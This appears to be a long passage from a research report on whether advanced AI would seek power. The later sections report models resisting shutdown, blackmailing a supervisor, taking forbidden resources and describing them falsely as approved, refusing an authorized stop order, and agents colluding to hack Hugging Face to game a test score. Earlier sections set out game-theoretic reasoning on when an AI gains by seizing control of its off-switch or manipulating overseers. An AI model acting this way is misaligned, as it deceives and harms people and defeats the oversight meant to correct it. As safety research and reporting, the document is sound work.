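Agents can have reasons to acquire restraints as well as to lose them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because this makes other agents more willing to deal with it. Such a restraint could outlast the reason for adopting it, since the agent would now value honouring contracts as an end in itself.

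### Aversion, attraction and training

At the end of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney briefly considers agents that also have preferences about their own actions. An agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, so we can't be certain that any given agent would seek it, however useful it is. But if we know nothing about the agent's values, he thinks it natural to suppose that an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities then cancel out, and the usefulness of power may still make the agent more likely to seek it than to avoid it.

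In an example of the author's own, each agent's feeling about seeking power is a random number between −10, a strong aversion, and +10, a strong attraction, with all values equally likely. If the power is worth 1 to the agent's other goals, the agent seeks it whenever its feeling is above −1, which happens 55 per cent of the time. If the power is worth 5, the agent seeks it 75 per cent of the time.

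Developers, however, try to make some values more likely than others. Suppose training lowers every agent's number by 6, so the feelings range from −16 to +4. Then 25 per cent of agents would seek power worth 1, and 45 per cent would seek power worth 5. All of them would seek power worth more than 16, because a large enough gain can outweigh any of these feelings. If near-absolute power is worth that much to an AI, a moderate dislike of seeking it won't be enough to stop the AI, and training would have to produce a firm prohibition or an aversion that grows with the amount of power.

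Rules written for AI systems can include both values to be weighed and prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gave the models general goals such as benefiting humanity. Carlsmith observed in 2024 that its section of rules limited how the models could pursue those goals. He added that whether developers can make an AI's real motives match such a document is a separate question.

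Garfinkel's comparison with car parts, which a factory doesn't assemble at random, is a good answer to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible values alone. It helps less in judging how much control developers have over what an AI ends up wanting. A manufacturer can test a car's brakes at full speed on a track, and the car won't behave better because someone is inspecting it. But developers can't safely test whether an AI would decline a real opportunity to take over the world, and an AI that recognized a simulated opportunity might decline it for that reason alone.

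## Must an agent's gain in power be humanity's loss?

An AI could gain a great deal of power without taking any from people. At the end of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney illustrates this with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along with it. Tarsney defines an agent's power by what it could bring about given how everyone else would actually respond. Each friend could get any pizza on the menu, so they all have absolute power over the order.

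That changes when two of them want different things and neither will give way. If one friend could guarantee anchovies whatever the others did, nobody else could guarantee a pizza without them. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly rivalrous, so one agent has more of it only if another has less. But the friends might still order a bigger pizza or have anchovies on half of it. Control over a decision that can go only one way is zero-sum between people who disagree about it, while resources are zero-sum only when the total is fixed.

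Much of people's power over AI systems depends on the systems' willingness to do what people ask. A far more capable AI that stayed willing would make people more powerful. If it stopped deferring, people could suddenly lose that power, even if the AI had acquired no new resources.

Alexander Turner's 2020 post *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* treats conflict as the usual case. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Most things Ogre might want to do take resources, and Giant guards those resources to protect its own power, so Ogre gains by dethroning Giant. Turner accepts that most agents want things besides power, but thinks they usually compete for resources too. How often they compete depends on how much they want, so two agents with modest needs could live in the same valley for years before they both wanted the same field.

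### Kinds of disempowerment

Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the capacity to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the money she earns, and her patients gain it from better health. Even power-over can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power-over *domination*.

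Instrumental convergence concerns power-to, which is an agent's ability to reach its goals. One agent can gain this kind of power without another losing it, and only domination always has a loser. Bales points out that the two senses are confused in the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. To repair the argument, its defenders would have to explain how an AI's greater abilities would reduce what people can do.

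Bales describes two further kinds of loss. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build decent lives, with food, shelter and friends. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization. Each can happen without the other. An AI that stripped the Earth for materials would incapacitate people without giving anyone an order. If people kept the Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy, people might live well and still have no say in nearly everything that happened. An AI that grew rich and hired people might improve their daily lives, but whether it would also dominate them is disputed. On one view, power over people is domination unless whoever holds it uses it in order to benefit them, while on another it is enough that they benefit, even if that isn't the aim.

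Bales argues that large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more likely if AI systems have broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that cover vast stretches of space and time. A system that only has to advise on one share trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilization. He adds that many systems with modest goals might together do the same damage.

Bales mostly leaves aside how bad each kind of loss would be. Incapacitating most people would be a catastrophe on almost any view, but disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Carlsmith treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but he allows that someone optimistic about the future misaligned systems would create could disagree. Humanity's loss of control would be worse if the machines filled the galaxy with paperclips than if they built a flourishing civilization.

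It also matters whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts survivors as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Relying on machines for work that people used to do doesn't meet that test, as long as people can still challenge and change the arrangement. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a permanent loss, so it would not include a period of domination that people could end. It might include comfortable lives under machines that nobody could ever overrule.

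### Power for the sake of safety

An agent with modest goals might still accumulate power endlessly to protect what it has. Thomas Hobbes argued this about people in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributed to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". Even people who would be content with moderate power seek more, he argued, because otherwise they can't be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. A satiable goal doesn't remove this motive, since the agent wants the extra power as protection from others.

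In chapter 13, Hobbes writes that a fearful man has reason to master others only until he sees no power great enough to endanger him. His remedy is a sovereign strong enough to make such precautions unnecessary.

States have no sovereign above them, and theorists of international relations disagree about how much power a state in that position has reason to seek. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), holds that states seeking only to survive will try to maximize their power, because they can never be certain of each other's intentions and the strongest state is the safest. They still weigh costs and hold back when an attack looks likely to fail. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), holds that states mainly want to keep their position and seek enough power for that. A state that gathers much more alarms the others, which arm themselves and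 join forces against it.

An AI that people can switch off is in some ways like a state with an armed neighbour. On Mearsheimer's view, the AI can't know whether people will want to shut it down next year, so it should take control of the switch, and of anyone who could build another, once the risk is acceptable. On Waltz's view, trying to take control of the switch is the surest way to get shut down, so the AI should make itself useful and seek only as much protection as people will tolerate.

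An example with invented numbers shows when each would be right. The risks are for a single year.

| The AI's position | Chance that people try to shut it down | Chance that they succeed if they try | Risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and compliant | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Openly gathering power | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| In almost total control | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Suppose an AI cares only about the next 50 years and would have to gather power openly for ten years before it had almost total control. It can expect to run for about 33 of those 50 years if it stays compliant and about eight if it tries to take control, so Waltz's advice is better. If it could take control at once, before anyone noticed, it could expect nearly 49 years, and Mearsheimer's advice would be better. An AI that cared about the future without limit would favour even the slow route, which gives it about 111 years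 on average, compared with 55 if it complies. Close monitoring can therefore give an AI that wants to avoid shutdown a reason for restraint, but less reliably if the AI cares about the very distant future.

The security motive also depends on how capable the AI is. Bales notes that a weak system can't control people, while a sufficiently advanced one has little to fear from them and little use for their labour. He calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and thinks it may not exist, because any system able to overpower people might already be so strong that it doesn't need to. This limit on the security motive resembles Hobbes's stopping point. An AI with nothing to fear from people has no security reason to rule them, but it might still want the land they live on.

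The motive doesn't require hostility either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. For almost any goal, the possibility that people will override such an AI lowers its expected success, so it would benefit from making an override less likely. It could do this by complying with people, becoming indispensable, influencing them or removing them. Clark's argument doesn't determine which of these the AI would choose.

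Even an AI that wanted only human welfare could have this motive. It wouldn't kill everyone, but it might manipulate the few people who hold the override. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 8 billion hold it, and that the AI weighs everyone's welfare equally (the figures are the author's). If capturing those 1,000 destroyed all their welfare and harmed nobody else, total welfare would fall by about one eight-millionth. The AI would accept that loss for any larger improvement in its chances of success. The rest of humanity might live very well and never learn that it had lost control. Clark adds that an AI unsure of its goals could prefer to keep the override, because people might use it to correct a mistake.

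An AI could also make itself safe from shutdown by leaving Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that machines don't need air or a mild climate, so an AI could cooperate with people while it built an industrial base on Mars or elsewhere. It would depend on Earth's factories for decades, so it would lose a lot by fighting early, and it would become less vulnerable to shutdown as the base grew. The patient AI in the extended version of Saklakov's model, described earlier, attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. If it could instead leave safely after 50 steps of cooperation, that threshold would rise to 69 per cent (again by the author's calculation). But people would have to let it build the base, and Potapov recognizes that they might not be able to trust it. Once independent, it would no longer fear people, but it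 could still return for Earth's resources.

### Trade or conquest

An AI that wants resources can also earn them. In April 2024, Barnett predicted in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short forum posts, that misaligned AI systems would mostly campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. He argued that the world is not zero-sum because specialization and large-scale production create new wealth, so such systems might well leave people better off. A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argued that rational parties usually do worse by going to war than by negotiating a deal, whatever their values. Simple economic models already assume that people don't care about each other's aims, and those models don't generally predict war.

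The political scientist James Fearon set out the reasoning behind this in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". Suppose that an AI and humanity are dividing a world worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs the AI *a* and humanity *h*. The AI can then expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and humanity can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share is between

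*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*

There is always such a share, because war destroys something that the two sides could have divided.

However, the terms of a settlement depend on each side's chance of winning a war. If the odds were even and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the world by fighting, the AI would settle for anything above 40 per cent. If it had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 per cent by fighting, it would demand at least 99.89 per cent. These figures are the author's own. A peaceful settlement would still be better for both sides, but humanity would keep at most 0.11 per cent. Barnett's argument therefore gives more reason to expect little violence than to expect people to keep much of their power.

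Fearon also explains why rational parties sometimes fight anyway. Each may hide its strength to get a better deal, and they may be unable to make binding promises. The second problem is serious when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 90 per cent chance next year, with war again reducing each side's payoff by 0.1. Humanity can expect 0.6 from fighting now, but next year the AI will concede at most 0.2. If the AI can't commit to a more generous deal, people have a reason to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack before they do.

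Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to use law to make peace more rewarding. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that humans and misaligned AI systems are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The next table illustrates this structure with payoffs chosen for this report, listing the AI's payoff first in each pair.

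| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, such as some animals have, would do little to protect people. The economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small deals over a long period. Suppose these deals raise what each side gets from mutual peace from 3 to 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5. A side that expects peace then does best to keep it. But a side that expects an attack still does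 best to attack too, so the rights make peace stable only when each side trusts the other to keep it.

The result also depends on trade being worth more than victory. If the AI could win almost without loss and would gain 100, a peace worth 7 would not stop it from fighting. Yudkowsky makes this point about the law of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Under that law, two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs six hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and four to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either. Making 30 of each without trade takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45.

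The law of comparative advantage compares trading with working alone, but Yudkowsky objects that a much stronger party has other options, such as taking the weaker party's resources. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to them than anything its inhabitants could sell. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay. People would be in a similar position if an AI could produce more with the sunlight they need to live than they could offer in exchange for it.

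People might not need to sell their labour if they owned enough property. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, considers a world around 2100 where AI systems do almost all the work and people live on income from land and companies. The AI systems could agree to stop paying them that income. A defender of the arrangement can reply that each system would fear the precedent, because a group that had seized human property might next seize the property of older or weaker machines. That fear could restrain systems that expect to be overtaken one day, but not a group that was sure of remaining the most powerful.

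The evidence from human trade is mixed as well. Bales cites a 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one of the others. He suggests that trade might therefore do most to keep the peace in a world with a single advanced AI, since many AIs could trade with each other and would need people less.

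### What sparing humanity would cost

Even if people had nothing to offer a superintelligence, it might leave them alone because doing so would take few of its resources. Some people expect this simply because the solar system is large. Yudkowsky was responding to them when he made the comparison, described earlier, between the sunlight that reaches Earth (about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output) and $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune.

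He accepts that the answer would be different if the AI had some fondness for life on Earth. He thinks the size of the solar system would then hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion people use roughly 800 gigawatts. That is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and about two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output, although growing food would take much more.

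The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others have argued for the opposite conclusion because sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources. An AI that cared about people only a trillionth as much as about everything else might still spare them. If its utility is linear in energy, a concern that slight would justify giving up only about a 450th of the Earth's sunlight while the AI controlled only the sun. It would justify giving up all of the Earth's sunlight once the AI controlled about 450 similar stars (by this report's arithmetic), and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to want far more than that. But the Earth may be worth more to the AI at the start, when taking it apart would help the AI expand sooner.

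The two sides then disagree about whether an AI would have even this much concern for people in particular. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out before buying three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. An AI with a few random minor interests would therefore be unlikely to have one in people. Christiano's side can answer that training isn't random in this way. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people, although they may learn to understand that concern without sharing it.

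An AI's slight concern for humans might also be the wrong kind. An AI that wanted humans to exist could keep a few thousand in a reserve, or breed humans who were easier to please. Sparing people could also expose the AI to a larger loss than the sunlight it gives up. If leaving them free raised its risk of losing everything by one in a billion, because they might build a rival, the expected loss would be more than twice the value of that sunlight. The AI could remove most of that risk by keeping people alive but taking away their computers.

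So an AI that is kind enough to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on people could save their lives without preserving their power. To let humanity decide what happens to the galaxy, the AI would have to give up control of it, and an AI willing to spend only a trillionth of its resources on people would not give up nearly that much. At best, this argument leads to Bales's case in which people keep the Earth and machines run everything else. That would be far better than extinction, but if it were permanent, it would still be disenfranchisement.

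### Competition between agents

Even if most AI systems sought little power, the few that sought more might end up with most of it. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would consider this a failure and build another, and if it stopped trying, a competitor would continue. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and he thinks training systems on increasingly hard problems makes them more tenacious by default. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything. A version that gave up a pawn when its win was certain would be no simpler to build.

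This claim is about which agents get built, copied and put in charge of resources. It doesn't imply that any particular agent wants power. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources belong to agents that spend part of their income on other things and grow by 5 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to agents that reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a year. After about 99 years, the second group owns half of all resources, and after 200 years it owns 99 per cent. No agent's goals have changed, and the agents in the second group may not value power, since they would grow just as fast if they reinvested out of habit.

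The argument works only if differences in growth last and nothing else affects who survives. According to Waltz, states suffer if they fail to look after themselves, but also if they grow strong enough to unite the others against them. In the example, the contented agents own nearly everything for decades and could tax or restrain the others in that time. Developers also select for more than tenacity. A company that shuts down an AI for hiding in the woods would presumably also shut down one that robbed its customers. That gives AI systems a reason to behave well or to avoid being caught, and training could favour either. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that competition would produce only easygoing systems, so he proposes an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

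Selection could also disempower people without any AI that resembles Ogre. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a culture that machines increasingly produce for each other and that changes faster than people can follow. Ideas would spread according to how well they did among AI systems, so an ideology hostile to people could spread without persuading any of them. At the extreme, whatever aims emerged from the interaction of many systems would shape culture, and people would have little influence over it. No single system would need to choose this outcome, so an AI's reluctance to seize power would not be enough to prevent it.

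## What do today's AI systems do when power conflicts with their other aims?

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models in situations where money, access or staying switched on would help them finish a task. In July 2026, models under test also broke into a real company's servers and tried to deceive real people. How far such behaviour supports the claim that advanced agents would seek power without limit depends on four questions:

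- *Is the power a means?* A model might resist shutdown in order to finish something, but it might also have misread its instructions or be imitating stories about robots.
- *What does the model give up for it?* It might break a rule, deceive its user or risk failing its task.
- *Does the model stop when the price rises?*
- *Does it stop when the task is done,* or when it has as much as the task needs?

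When a model breaks a rule to gain access, its action shows that the benefit *B* outweighed the cost *C* at that moment, but not by how much. To measure the difference, researchers would have to raise *C* until the model stopped. To learn whether it would ever stop seeking more access, they would have to leave it running after it had everything it needed.

### Games and written answers

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure power-seeking. Agents play text-based games whose scenes are labelled for points, achievements, unethical acts and power. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world. It counts four kinds: physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. An agent's score is its total over a game, averaged over several games. An agent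 that has to get rich to win can score the same as one that hoards money it will never use, so the score alone can't show whether an agent sought power as a means to another goal or when it would have stopped seeking more.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written tasks on evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. A second model judges whether each answer expresses reasoning in pursuit of instrumental goals.

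*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the test to follow one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning was 25 per cent after the first stage and 38 per cent after the second. It peaked at 46 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from about 36 per cent after the first stage to 22 per cent at the end.

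More reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily produce more power-seeking in these models. But this training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, and extra money or a longer life is little help with those. The figures are also rough, since a second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average, and on only 55 per cent at the peak. A model also gives up nothing by writing about copying itself, so these results don't show how much it would give up for power or whether it would stop seeking more.

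### Models facing shutdown

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, gave models a choice between accepting shutdown and causing harm to prevent it. In its best-known scenario, Claude 4 read company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Within this fictional setting, the model resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

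Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) warn in *Instrumental Choices* that role-play tests can make it unclear whether a model is behaving as it would in real use or playing an assigned part. They also note that behaviour in the blackmail study changed when the researchers manipulated the models' awareness of being tested.

Newer models have responded differently. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, in which every model refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit a length limit before reaching a decision, but they appeared to be heading towards a refusal. Developers may have trained the behaviour away, or the models may have learned to recognize a famous test. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

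In a simpler experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked thirteen models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

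Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

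A team at Google DeepMind argued that the models had faced an ambiguous request, since their instructions to solve the problems conflicted with the notice about shutdown. When the team specified that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out, none of the three models it tested resisted, even when told they would be wiped and replaced. The models also always complied when the team asked for shutdown only after the last problem.

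Someone who expects instrumental convergence can reply that ambiguity doesn't rule it out. A model that avoids shutdown because it still has problems to solve is reasoning much like Omohundro's chess robot, and a clear instruction may outweigh that reasoning. This seems right, but it means that most of these models gave less weight to staying switched on than to obeying one clear sentence. Grok 4 needed a much stronger sentence, so models can differ widely in how much it takes to stop them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that no one would have been harmed if a model had kept solving problems. The tests therefore can't show how a model weighs shutdown against people's safety.

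A model can also resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to power. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, where people often protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, this behavior would make shutdown harder without being an example of instrumental convergence.

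### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their own test undramatic. They gave ten models seven computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that gave the model more money, access or time. In the cloud job, for example, the model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all.

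The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, although their true rates could still be up to about 1.8 per cent (author's calculation, at 95 per cent confidence). The table compares six of the conditions. The author calculated some of the counts from the percentage differences in the study.

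| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the job | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

In the two conditions where the shortcut was permitted, the models used it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. This is the clearest evidence that they treated the shortcut as a means. It is also some evidence against a hidden long-term goal, because spare credits or access would be useful for many such goals even when the current job didn't need them, but it is weak because each run was short and took place in a sealed environment, where a model could have done little with anything it gained.

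Forbidding the shortcut also made a difference, cutting its use from 17 runs to 4 when the approved route was open. Blocking the approved route raised the number to 37, but the models still didn't take the forbidden shortcut in more than 80 per cent of the runs where the approved route was blocked, even though this usually meant failing the job. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. An agent weighing the rule against the job should break the rule more readily when the job matters more, so either the models gave little weight to being told that success was critical, or they broke the rule too rarely for the effect to show.

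In one case, a cloud service was still 500 credits short even after the approved savings. GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 credits from another team. This is only one run, but few records show how much a model takes when it takes resources without permission.

Most of the models that took shortcuts seem to have known about the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that 83 of the 86 shortcuts were meant to complete the job. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. Some models then described their actions inaccurately. Gemini Flash, for instance, called an unauthorized transfer "finance-approved". The researchers don't take such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and found no coherent planning against users.

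In a small follow-up, they reran the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, with the approved route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. In Carlsmith's terms, the last change improved the best alternative. However, 18 runs are too few to compare the measures precisely.

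### Running a computer system

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux system. Each model worked through ten administration tasks in a row, such as setting up a server or creating a user account. Depending on the run, the instructions included one, both or neither of two warnings: that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, and that people would check for shortcuts.

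Another model then looked for signs that the system had acquired resources, escaped oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these. Corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, so they could have missed some cases.

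The threat of termination alone didn't increase flagged behaviour overall. The rate was 1 per cent with the threat and 2 per cent with neither warning. However, Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its score after finishing a task. If the score was below 70 per cent, it went back to repair earlier failures, and it did this more often when the threat was present. It said openly that it wanted to get above the threshold. This was self-preservation as a means, but the model pursued it by doing more of its assigned work, and it aimed only to pass a fixed score.

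Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started the next task before anyone had assigned it. It could see the names of the coming tasks, treated the list as permission to continue, and guessed what each one required. Azarm and colleagues think this was mostly confusion. A failure to stop is therefore poor evidence of power-seeking unless researchers also know how the model interpreted its task.

Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert ordering them to abandon their work. The alert contained the correct authorization code, but Opus 4.6 rejected it in 60 to 70 per cent of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 40 per cent. Opus called it an attempt at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking, which makes a large difference to the headline figures. The models had some reason to be suspicious, because the alert arrived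 as an ordinary user's message, but an operator sending it in a real emergency would have faced the same refusal.

Models that needed 16 to 20 steps on a task sought power in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for those that needed five or fewer. Longer attempts give a model more chances to do something a judge will flag, so length alone may explain some of the difference. The difference still fits the pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, where models mostly sought extra power after the approved route had failed. Grok 4 Fast, which sought power least often, tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five steps.

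### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents gained access to its servers.

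Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI risks, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where noted.

Many of the agents on the board had received impossible tasks by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Omohundro imagined a robot that robs banks to pay for chess books. These agents similarly acquired access, allies and shared tools for the narrow purpose of improving their results on a test.

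The Hugging Face agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined it because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Thorstad cites GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours, which showed that a model could recognize a harmful plan in conversation. The agents recognized one during their work and still carried it out, which is evidence against relying on moral understanding alone.

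Some agents also gave up their own chances of success by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their runs but give the others useful information. An agent that put its own survival or task first would be unlikely to do this. However, recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and argued that some of them had no score left to lose. So the agents often saw the sacrifice as small, and we can't infer that they would have given up something they still expected to win.

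The investigation doesn't establish whether the agents would have stopped on their own. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after many runs had ended and the attack had turned up little that would help fool the scorer. We can't tell how much of the drop came from agents abandoning the attack and how much from runs ending.

### The UK institute's test

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behaviour in one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Across 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

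Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs included such an action (the percentages are the author's own).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

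The agent was still trying to solve its exercise. Some faulty instructions led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules, much like the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But AISI notes this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to succeed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive outsiders. AISI also can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed the situation was fictional.

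The case gives a troubling hint about how an agent responds to resistance. When a refusal and a public challenge made the plan harder, the agent looked for ways to continue. But neither took away anything the agent is known to have valued, except time, so we don't know what loss would have stopped it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, before anyone could see whether the agent would have given up its false identities after solving the exercise.

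### What to make of the record

Before these incidents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them hard to remove. The companies could withdraw from the assessment without any announcement, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them influenced some of its decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

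METR (2026) found in a June summary that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* attributes the overreach to training that rewards models for being very aggressive about solving problems, or about convincing people that they have.

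The July incidents fit both of METR's findings. Agents broke into a company and tried to manipulate strangers, but they did so for a test score and a security exercise. On a pessimistic reading, this is how instrumental convergence should look at an early stage. The agents found that access, allies and false identities would help with a narrow goal, and neither the law nor other people's interests stopped them. They didn't need a lasting ambition to rule, and a more capable system could do far more damage for equally narrow reasons.

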